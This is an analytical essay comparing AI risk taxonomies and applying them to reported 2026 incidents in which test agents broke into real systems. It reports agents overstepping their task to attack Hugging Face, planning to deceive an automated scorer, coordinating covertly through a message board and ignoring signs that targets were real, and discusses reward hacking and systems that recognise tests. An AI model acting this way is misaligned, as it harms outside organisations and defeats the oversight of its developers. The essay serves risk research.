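Kosoy restated Critch's argument in steps. Any method of alignment reduces capability somewhat. Under competition, systems that can't cooperate must either lose their market or give up some alignment, which leads to catastrophe if it continues. Systems that can cooperate would agree to stay aligned. They would also do better commercially because they could make mutually beneficial deals, so firms would have good reason to use the technical knowledge once it existed.

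She thought this argument had merit but overlooked that, if single-single alignment works and each system serves its own person or organisation, people can ask those systems to design the cooperation. Even an uncooperative system would have a reason to make itself cooperative if it thought its peers might do the same. She added that these questions needed much more research. Another commenter asked why Critch's automated executives wouldn't warn their boards, propose a scheme and take it to the other companies, many of which would also be looking for one.

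Carl Shulman applied the point to governments, arguing that an honest AI adviser would tell its government that an unregulated race was about to kill its leaders along with everyone else. He thought only a few governments would have to agree. He put the combined annual output of the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China at over $54 trillion, and noted that they had regulated companies and invaded countries for much less serious reasons. He expected reasonably effective alignment to remove most of the risk, though he acknowledged that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance of a race between cultures ending in involuntary human extinction this century, and about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

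Aligned advisers can also be wrong. One commenter described a version of the Flash War in which leaders hand military decisions to systems that are aligned but poor at bargaining. The systems sincerely recommend automatic retaliation, the leaders accept, and war follows. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to systems that couldn't forecast the danger. The commenter was less sure, since leaders might assume that a system better than people at most tasks was better at this one too.

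Kosoy's remedy also depends on timing, because systems must become capable enough to design an agreement before competition weakens the boards' control over them. Shulman himself thought the more important coordination problems would arise earlier, between the people developing AI.

The pricing experiments of 2026 offer some indirect evidence. The four Claude models in Lee's experiment served their imaginary owners well at the customers' expense, so the harm came from systems that did what their owners asked. The four GPT models set high prices that hurt the owners too, which is closer to the failure that Kosoy and Christiano describe.

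The Claude result also shows that AI sellers can reach an outcome that suits all of them without outside help, even if inertia was a large part of the reason. But the customers had no say in that outcome. In the Production Web, Critch expects the machines to bargain successfully over simple goals, such as more production, and to fail over complicated ones, such as keeping people safe. High prices are a simple goal, so these experiments fit his prediction, but they hardly test it because nobody asked the models to negotiate for anything complicated. The effect of outside enforcement in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggests that an agreement on safety may need enforcement too, even if AI systems draft it.

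### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including David Krueger, January 2025) revived the argument. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. A company needs workers and a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people influence even where they have no formal power. As AI takes over this work, institutions have less reason to serve people, and formal controls such as voting and consumer choice may weaken too. Losing influence in one area can lead to losing it in another, for example when companies use their wealth to shape politics. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence this way without any AI system trying to seize power.

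This account needs fewer assumptions than the Production Web. It doesn't require any company to adopt production as its ultimate goal or any executive to betray the board.

In a comment on LessWrong, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that this kind of failure was plausible if developers could align single systems at little extra cost, and he cited Kosoy's and Christiano's earlier replies to Critch. He was more worried that people might use aligned AI to seize power, which he considered a different problem with different remedies. Kulveit answered that companies, states and other institutions, rather than individuals, develop and deploy most AI, and that these institutions are less aligned with people than they seem. AI systems that served them faithfully could therefore still leave people without power.

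Kulveit's answer extends the earlier point about share prices. It also shows that "single-single alignment" is ambiguous, because the term covers alignment with either one person or one organisation. If every person had a capable and loyal AI adviser, Greenblatt's objection would be hard to answer as long as people still had votes, savings or shares for the advisers to use. If the loyal systems belong mainly to institutions, much depends on whether people can still control those institutions when they no longer work there. Christiano assumed they could, because shareholders who disliked a chief executive would vote for another.

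### What the answers imply for accident, misuse and structure

If Kosoy and Christiano are right, the Production Web is mainly a series of accidents. The software behaves in ways its owners didn't intend, which is enough to meet the early definitions of accident risk. Competition spreads the faulty software, but it is a background cause, as commercial pressure may have been in the Uber crash. The story could still count as structural under the definition of Shah and colleagues, but that label would be little help in finding the remedy, which would be an alignment method cheap enough for every company to use.

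If Critch is right about the boards, aligning every system removes the accidents but leaves a structural risk. Each executive follows its board's instructions, and each board has a sensible reason for giving them, but together they produce an outcome that all the boards would want to avoid. The risk described in *Gradual Disempowerment* is also structural, as long as the systems serve the institutions that deploy them.

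Alignment doesn't remove misuse on either view and could make it worse, since a system that reliably serves its owner would also serve an owner who wants to seize power. Critch's efficient subculture is close to this case, because he describes its members as misaligned with the survival of humanity and their technology as aligned with the members. The boards are harder to classify because they mean no harm, but a board that ignores its executive's warning would be reckless on the five-level scale that Krueger suggested.

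Between these cases, the answer depends on how much alignment slows a system down. If an aligned system is nearly as fast as an unaligned one, companies can adopt it without an agreement, and those that don't are simply careless or malicious. If it is much slower, engineers may know exactly how to prevent the accident while no company can do so alone without falling behind its competitors. The harm is then an accident with a structural cause, and faster aligned systems and a rule that binds every company would each help to prevent it.

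## Does the three-way division still work when AI systems act as agents?

Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI system that writes code. Programmers review its changes, and it earns a reward for each one they accept and deploy. It learns to get changes accepted rather than to write good code, so it takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. The developers come to trust it, give it more permissions and check it less. The system then slips in a flaw that lets it release code without review, and releases a lot of poor work.

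Zwetsloot and Dafoe's division has no obvious place for this case, because it treats people as the agents and AI as something they use or build. Nobody used the coding system to cause harm. Its engineers chose a poor reward, but the system took the later steps while getting around their checks.

Harm caused by an AI agent with a wrong objective still counts as an accident, since Amodei and colleagues include wrong objectives among the causes of accidents. But the category also includes harm caused by a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings, and the two systems need different remedies.

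Testing is a good remedy in the case of the car. Suppose a system misbehaves 1% of the time. If it behaves the same way in tests, 500 tests have a 99% chance of catching it misbehaving at least once. If it recognises 99% of the tests and behaves well in those, the chance falls to about 5%.

### Misalignment and mistakes

Shah and colleagues have no category called accidents. They use two narrower ones, misalignment and mistakes, alongside misuse and structural risks.

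| Area | What happens | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker uses AI to attack critical infrastructure | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | An AI gives answers that it knows are wrong but that stand up to people's checks | The AI is an adversary |
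| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | An AI running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from how several parties interact, and changing one of them wouldn't prevent it | People gradually lose control as AI takes over political and economic responsibilities | Incentives and culture |

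They separated the areas this way because each needs different remedies, but they stress that the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". If a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the case involves both misalignment and misuse.

Whether a harm counts as misalignment or a mistake depends on whether the system caused it "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues define very broadly. A system's behaviour is misaligned if the reasons for the harm lie in the system or its training and its designers wouldn't endorse them, even if the system can't state those reasons. If a chatbot jokes about death to someone at a funeral without having been told where they are, the joke is a mistake, because the reason for the harm lies outside the system. But a loan model that rejects more applicants from a minority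 group is misaligned if some part of it responds to their minority status.

This definition is fairly easy to apply because investigators don't have to decide whether a machine has beliefs in the way people do. But it puts ordinary statistical bias in the same category as the coding system that gets around its reviewers. The category is much wider than "rogue AI", and some of its members would not try to pass a test.

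The definitions of misuse and misalignment also leave out harm that the developer intends. For example, neither covers a company that builds an AI system to seize power and gets one that obeys.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly reduce the risk from misalignment while increasing the risk from misuse, though in principle other techniques could avoid this. If they are right, this is a reason to keep the two categories separate. They consider hypothetical AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work. If its goals differ from its designers', it may try to take power from people, because power is useful for almost any goal. If its goals match its operators', the danger is misuse, since some operators may be malicious.

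The claim about power is disputed. One objection discussed in the paper is that extreme power may serve an AI system's goal no better than moderate power would. The paper responds that this is doubtful for open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, where more resources would keep helping. It calls the argument credible but doesn't claim to have established it.

This argument doesn't show that misalignment needs its own category, because classing it as a kind of accident would also separate it from misuse. The better reason for a separate category is that ordinary testing isn't enough for a system that can recognise tests.

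### Other ways to divide the risks

Several other schemes also include a category for AI systems that act against people's wishes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment. It cites a 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues, which lists nearly the same four sources of catastrophic risk: rogue AIs, malicious use, organisational risks and AI races. Their agreement is weak evidence that four is the right number, since the later scheme draws on the earlier one.

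Hendrycks and colleagues describe their four sources of risk as internal, intentional, accidental and environmental causes. "Accidental" here refers to organisations with poor safety practices, so a rogue AI no longer counts as an accident. They call all four "proximate causes", including the AI race, which is the environmental one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had introduced structure because they thought a focus on proximate causes left it out. But Hendrycks and colleagues also describe the race as a background cause. For example, a company in a hurry might spend less on information security, its system might leak, and someone malicious might then use it.

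Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, take a different approach and sort harms to society by who is accountable for them. They ask up to five questions about the people who created the technology:

1. Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating it? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
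3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, wilful indifference.
5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponisation, and if so, it is Type 6, state weaponisation.

Every harm fits somewhere in Critch and Russell's scheme because each question has only two possible answers. They point out that covering every harm doesn't make a scheme useful, since one could also sort all harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month. Their scheme does fill the gap in Shah and colleagues' definitions. When a company builds an obedient AI system to seize power, the harm is Type 5 if the company means to harm people and Type 4 if it merely accepts that people will be harmed.

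None of the questions is about the AI system's own aims. The coding system would be Type 3 if its developer foresaw no substantial risk to society, and Type 4 if the developer foresaw the risk and went ahead. The system and the technical remedy would be the same in both cases. This is reasonable in a scheme about accountability, but it means the scheme can't replace a category for misalignment.

Accountability may become harder to trace. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes a "recursive diffusion" of accountability, in which models train other models, agents create sub-agents and users' feedback changes the systems. The chain of responsible parties then keeps changing. If this became common, more harms would fall under Type 1, and the category would be less informative about each one.

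The table applies the schemes to the competition in the Production Web and to a single system that defies its developer. Critch and Russell classify the Production Web themselves, and the other entries follow from each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Competition in the Production Web | One AI system that defies its developer |
|---|---|---|
| Accident, misuse and structure | Structural | Accident |
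| Shah and colleagues | Structural | Misalignment |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race | Rogue AI |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Competitive deployment | Autonomous misalignment |
| Critch and Russell | Diffusion of responsibility | Type 2, 3 or 4, depending on what the developer expected |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Systemic | Probably a malfunction |

If the companies' software is misaligned, as Kosoy and Christiano think, the story belongs in both columns under most of these schemes. Under Critch and Russell's scheme, it stays in Type 1 because no single group created the software.

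Every scheme has a category that covers the competition, and adding one for misalignment doesn't change how the competition is classified. The lack of a misalignment category is therefore a problem for the word "accident", but it is no reason to stop calling harmful RAAPs structural.

Responsibility can be diffuse without a RAAP. Critch and Russell's real example of Type 1 is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage. A RAAP can also occur where responsibility isn't diffuse. If one company had created all the management software in the Production Web, the story would no longer be Type 1, but the firms that bought the software would still be under the same pressure to automate.

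### Copies of one model

A single supplier creates a further problem because its customers may all be using the same agent. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances.

Suppose a thousand firms buy their supplies through copies of one AI model, which trusts any supplier that claims to hold a certain certificate. Fraudulent suppliers discover this and cheat all the firms. Swapping two firms' copies changes nothing, because the copies are identical, and removing one firm leaves 999 others to cheat. The harm therefore passes the swap and removal checks, yet the developer could end it by retraining the model once.

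*Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, says that a flaw in every agent "becomes a structural property of the system". This fairly describes how the flaw spreads, but the flaw isn't structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because no incentive keeps it in place and the firms would gladly remove it.

The replacement test can deal with copies of a model if the tester runs it twice, once on a single copy and once on every copy. The results depend on why the copies do harm.

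| Why the agents do harm | Replace one copy | Retrain one model everywhere | Change what firms gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw that doesn't benefit the firms | Harm continues | Harm ends | Little direct effect |
| The same flaw in several developers' models | Harm continues | Part of the harm ends | Little direct effect |
| Behaviour that benefits the firms | Harm continues | Harm ends until firms switch to another model | Harm ends |

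Behaviour produces a RAAP here only if it benefits the firms, because their choice of supplier is the control loop. If one developer made its pricing model less likely to keep prices high, for example, firms could switch to a rival's model. The developer's fix would last only if no rival sold a model that kept prices high, or if firms found switching too expensive.

A shared flaw can easily be mistaken for a robust process because it also defeats redundancy. Suppose one AI reviewer misses 10% of the faults in a design. Three reviewers that err independently would all miss the same fault only 0.1% of the time, but three copies that make the same errors would still miss 10%. Removing or replacing one of the copies wouldn't change the result, but the cause is their shared errors rather than competition or feedback. According to the Gradient Institute, the failure is also hard to notice because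 unanimous agreement looks like confirmation.

### How alike are different developers' models?

If models from different companies make the same errors, retraining one of them will achieve less. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same errors, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both got wrong, because two good models will often agree by both being right.

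On a leaderboard with 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. On the smaller leaderboard, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher for pairs from the same company, and 5 or 6 points higher when one model's accuracy was a standard deviation higher.

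Kim and colleagues also had language models rank job applicants from real CVs, in simulated markets where every firm interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently and at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, the figure was about 20%. Part of this gap is justified, since 20 careful human recruiters would also tend to reject the same unsuitable people.

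The comparison with random guessing has a similar weakness, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter comparison that preserves each model's tendency to choose particular wrong answers. It reports that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models shared some of their confident errors on 46 difficult science questions. But the sample was very small, with only 12 shared errors in one comparison, so the paper adds little to Kim and colleagues' result.

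*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than a single model. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The vote may have done worse partly because it gave weak models the same weight as strong ones, but shared errors made it much harder for the weak models' mistakes to cancel out.

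Models also make similar choices when many answers are equally valid. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty developers to choose one answer to questions of this kind, and "oak" made up 95% of the answers to one of them. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% named mustard. It isn't clear that models are becoming more alike over time. Newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models conformed more than their predecessors, but the latest generation of Claude reversed the trend. There was no overall trend after controlling for size class.

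These figures weaken one kind of evidence for RAAPs. If an outcome stays the same when a researcher replaces one company's model with another's, the process may be robust, or the two models may be very similar. A test that swaps only current language models covers a narrow range of agents, and its result may not hold for people or for a different kind of AI.

However, models that make many of the same mistakes on quiz questions may still act differently. In Lee's pricing experiment, Claude sellers kept their profits much closer to the monopoly level than DeepSeek sellers did. Replacing one developer's model everywhere could therefore have a large effect in some markets.

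### Can copies choose to behave differently?

Similarity between agents matters less if they can act differently when similarity becomes a disadvantage. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language models and a group of people on open questions, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for matching a partner's answer, or for avoiding it. The partner was always of the same type, so in the main comparison each model played against a copy of itself.

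| Task | Copies of one model that gave the same answer | People who gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Match the partner | 72% | 31% |
| Differ from the partner | 27% | 3.5% |

The models responded to the rewards, and they often noted in their written reasoning that an obscure answer would be safer when the aim was to differ. But they were much worse than people at giving different answers. Two independent copies that reason alike tend to arrive at the same obscure answer.

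Choosing at random would solve the problem, because two players who each pick one of n answers this way match with probability 1/n, which is under 4% for the letters of the alphabet. Ballestero and colleagues found that models did better if they first wrote a long list of answers and then chose one randomly. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied, also helped, but it made matching harder and didn't fully close the gap with people. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern to a smaller degree.

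*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two choices match and the other wins if they differ. A predictable player can be exploited, so in the standard version two copies of a model playing the same role should agree only about half the time. When the models reasoned without help, copies in one of the two roles agreed at least 83% of the time in every game, with one exception. Access to an outside random number source reduced agreement to about half for three models, but copies of another model, Gemma 4, still agreed more than 90% of the time in two of the three versions of the game.

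These results complicate the incentive check. Suppose a thousand trading agents all sell at the same moment. Rewarding firms for selling at different times might be enough to solve the problem with human traders, but copies of one model could respond by all switching to the same new moment. Someone who saw the rule fail might wrongly conclude that incentives had nothing to do with the harm. The remedy could require both a new incentive and a technical change, such as a random delay for each agent.

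### When does a group count as one agent?

Copies of an AI system can act alike without any contact. AI agents can also communicate and work towards a shared goal, so the group itself might be an agent. Hammond and colleagues call this "emergent agency" and list it among seven factors that can make systems with many agents fail. They worry that harmless agents could form a group with goals or abilities that no individual member has.

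In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch offers an informal definition for readers who want to view processes as agents. A RAAP counts as an agent if its boundary (the line between it and its surroundings) cuts across the boundaries of the "host agents" that carry it out, and if it tends to keep functioning when someone interferes with one of those hosts.

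A company could meet both conditions, since it includes its employees' work but not their private lives, and it carries on if one of them leaves. But a price war may also meet them, since it includes the shops' pricing decisions but not the rest of their business, and it continues if one shop drops out. The second condition is close to what makes a process a RAAP, so the definition excludes very little.

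Critch advises against using the definition in his essay, to avoid confusion. He wants readers to look for control loops outside the usual "cast" of people, companies and machines, and he warns against anthropomorphising what they find. Someone who thinks of the price war as an agent, for example, may look for its plans or its weaknesses in an argument, when it would be more useful to ask why each shop follows the others.

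His advice is less convincing for AI agents that deliberately coordinate. If they share information, divide up a task and change their plan when someone blocks it, describing the group as an agent with a goal may be a better way to predict its next step than describing each member. This description isn't useful for a price war, because the participants have no shared plan.

The evidence that language models can coordinate in this way is mixed. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which groups of ten agents tried to reach a target number together. Several models showed signs of coordination, to varying degrees. Many groups still got stuck overcorrecting, guessing too high and then too low. To break out of this, members would have had to take on different roles. More recently, the Gradient Institute wrote that agents in training and testing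 at leading AI companies, each meant to work alone, had found one another and begun working together without explicit instructions.

Even when people agree on the facts, they may classify a harm differently depending on whether they count a group of agents as one agent. If a hundred agents attack a computer network together and would have succeeded without any one of them, changing one agent would not have prevented the attack, so it meets Shah and colleagues' condition for a structural risk. If the hundred count as a single agent, the attack is a case of misalignment, assuming that the developer didn't want it.

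### Is a fourth category enough?

Adding a category for misalignment works well for single systems. It separates the coding system from the car that misreads its surroundings, and it leaves the misuse and structure categories mostly unchanged. The new categories overlap, but so did the old ones, so the overlap is no reason to reject the new division.

The uncertainty about what counts as one agent is harder to remove, but it already arises with companies and their employees. AI makes such cases more common because one developer can supply thousands of apparently separate decision-makers. Analysts can handle most of these cases by saying which level they mean. For example, they can say that a harm would still occur if any one copy were removed, but not if the model were retrained.

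The best argument that the three-way division is breaking down comes from groups of agents that develop a joint aim. Shah and colleagues write that examining a model is enough to tell whether it is misaligned for a given input, whereas assessing misuse, mistakes and structural risks also requires examining how people deploy it. A group's aim may depend on which agents can communicate and what they say to one another, in which case examining the model alone would not reveal it. In that respect the harm resembles a structural risk. But it may not come from competition or any other incentive that a regulator could change, and the group may resist correction as a single misaligned system would.

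One could broaden "misalignment" to cover groups, or add a fifth category for them. The assessment would also have to change, because a developer that tested each copy separately might find nothing wrong with any of them.

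## How should the 2026 incidents with AI agents be classified?

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a security test that each was supposed to take alone. Many found a way to communicate, and several hundred then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and two of its staff spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research.

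In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. To measure how well its models could do this, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards in its products. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could install software through a shared internal service. Some discovered they could also use it to leave messages for one another.

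Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They took over parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied some private data, using previously unknown security flaws and login credentials they had found online. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

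OpenAI did not intend the agents' behaviour. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as misaligned with the agents' assigned tasks and says that no human directed it.

### What were the agents after?

Early coverage in July suggested that the agents were looking for answers to the test and may not have regarded this as cheating (Fortune, 2026). METR's findings a month later differ on both points.

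Agents on the board had quickly worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into the target. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and hoped to learn how it worked from material on Hugging Face.

METR used an AI model to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. These figures are rough, because the two motives often overlapped and METR had little time to check the results. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that some of the model's analysis was misleading. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions.

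OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag and didn't include the scorer the agents had anticipated, so they could have passed by submitting the flag they already had.

Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for carrying on. A few refused to take part. In the records it searched, METR found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which an agent tried to.

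### Accident, misalignment or structure?

The intrusion was an accident as Amodei and colleagues define the word, because the agents' behaviour was harmful and unintended. Misuse doesn't fit, since OpenAI had ordered an attack only on the test targets and nobody used the agents to harm Hugging Face.

But "accident" leaves out that many agents continued after recognising that they had gone beyond their task. Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment covers this if the reasons for the harm lie partly in the system or its training. OpenAI's August technical report gives evidence that they do. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library obtained the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. Such cheating became more common during the training that led to the main model in the attack, an internal research model that OpenAI never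 meant to release. OpenAI had also trained that model to persist and to collaborate with other agents.

Classifying the incident as misalignment alone leaves out the conditions of the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products.

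Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the shared service in this way, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, while the leaders handling the problem still didn't know how significant the agents' communication was.

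OpenAI already had a system that monitors models' written reasoning but hadn't applied it to this test. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, the intrusion doesn't meet Shah and colleagues' definition of a structural risk, which excludes harms that a change to one system's safety controls would have prevented. But the estimate is OpenAI's own, and an alert helps only if staff act on it. In June, they had failed to do so.

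The case looks more structural if each of the 700 attackers counts as a separate agent. But OpenAI could have stopped them all by ending the test, without needing its competitors to agree.

The intrusion is therefore best described as misalignment, though a badly designed test and a weak response to warnings made it much more likely. The security news site CyberScoop reports that OpenAI similarly concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. The technical report also attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. "Rare" is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report, because agents had been leaving one another messages in the same service since May.

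The messages also changed what individual agents did. One agent wrote that it shouldn't harm real systems and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. Agents sometimes restrained each other, too. When one suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security), and the first dropped the idea.

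### Did the attack depend on particular agents?

Many of the agents were replaceable. The agent that started the main message board doesn't seem to have been essential, because other agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier. It later passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then assigned work to many others. During the attack, other coordinators took over most of the job of assigning work.

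The message board also survived a disturbance. OpenAI erased all the messages when it rebuilt the shared service in early July. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to leave messages.

A control loop is possible but isn't needed to explain the board's return. Thousands of agents had hard tasks and access to the same service, and any of them could have started a new board. The main model had also been in training while the earlier board existed, so its agents may have learned to look for one. The board's return therefore doesn't show that agents with different training would have rebuilt it.

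METR identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack. All of them had stopped running by early on 12 July, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. The fall suggests that the attack fails the removal check, but it could also have happened because many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR couldn't determine, or because the attack had produced little useful information about the scorer. The remaining agents also had a new coordinator by the following day.

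It is harder to tell whether the attack depended on a particular model, because the published reports don't say how many agents OpenAI launched with each one. About 95% of the agents involved used the internal research model and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI launched equal numbers of each, agents using the internal model were about 19 times as likely to take part, but if 95% of the agents it launched used that model, both kinds were equally likely to take part.

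Another event suggests that different models could continue the same process. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found code and security keys that earlier agents had left in the shared service, and used them to regain administrator access to it. They didn't need contact with the earlier agents to do this. But both models came from OpenAI and ran on its systems, so the event is evidence about only a narrow range of possible replacements.

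### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own security test runs. It found six in which its model Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes these runs, all of which used test environments from Irregular, an outside contractor. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

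| Model | What it did | When there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation |
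| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 possible targets and entered one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. A harness is the software and settings that surround a model during a test. A summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also attributes the incidents to misconfigured test environments, though it is AI-generated and doesn't represent the OECD's official view.

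This description fits the internal model best. In Shah and colleagues' terms, its attack was mainly a mistake, because the false information about internet access came from outside the system. The description fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued after recognising that the company was real. In two of its four runs, however, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, so the false information may still have influenced it. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed about its environment.

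The company has an interest in blaming the set-up more than its models, but it published details that count against its own interpretation. It also said in July that it was discussing an independent review with METR.

The three incidents look like a swap check, since different models did similar things after receiving the same false information. All three models entered real systems, but only one, Anthropic's newest, stopped once it concluded that a target was real. Anthropic suggests that more advanced models may respond better, but cautions that the incidents weren't a controlled comparison.

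Anthropic also searched specifically for runs in which a model had entered a real system, so a model that noticed the open connection and left it alone wouldn't be on its list. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this doesn't show how often a model attacks when it can reach real systems. If the connection had been open in only 600 of the runs, for example, the rate would be 1%. Using the incidents as a swap check would require knowing how many runs each model had with an open connection, and what it did in each of them.

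### Why did several companies have similar incidents?

Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests, and accounts of both cases name Irregular. Including OpenAI and Anthropic, four developers have now had models do something broadly similar. This may look like a replacement test on whole companies, in which the harm recurs whichever company builds the model.

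After the first two companies disclosed incidents, nine days apart, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the disclosures "do not establish an industry pattern", though they did show that the risk was real. The timing of the disclosures is weak evidence of a common cause. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but the company found it only because OpenAI's announcement had prompted a search.

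A shared test set-up could explain the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, even if their models weren't similar. If these developers used the same contractor, a similar error in its environments could have exposed all their models to the internet. A shared set-up can't explain the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in OpenAI's own test environment, where agents had to exploit security flaws to get out. It also doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued its attack while the internal model stopped.

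The developers may also have trained their models in similar ways. A model that is rewarded for completing difficult tasks may learn to keep trying when it should stop, and to treat any system it can reach as a possible way to succeed. OpenAI's training records support this for its own models. METR adds that other companies' agents have reportedly improvised message boards too, so the habit is less likely to be peculiar to OpenAI's models. But similar training doesn't explain why Claude could reach the internet or why staff took so long to notice.

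Competitive haste could explain those failures. Companies that want to release a model before their rivals may spend less time checking test environments and reading the records. OpenAI resumed its security tests within days of a serious breach of its own systems. Anthropic says checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. However, Anthropic attributes these gaps to a misunderstanding with its contractor, OpenAI attributes them to poor procedures for passing on warnings, and neither blames competition. Organisations without rivals make such errors too. Haste also does little to explain why one model stopped and another didn't.

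These explanations predict different things, but they are compatible. Haste could lead several companies to rely on one contractor without checking its work, and similar training could make their models more likely to exploit any gap the contractor leaves.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test set-up | Incidents are concentrated in one contractor's environments and largely end once it corrects them | The number of incidents and of runs with an open connection, for each contractor |
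| Similar training | Models from different developers also try to leave properly sealed environments, and do so more after certain kinds of training | The same tests on several developers' models, at different stages of training |
| Competitive haste | Companies skip more checks when a rival is close to releasing a model | Internal schedules and decisions, compared with those of developers under less pressure |

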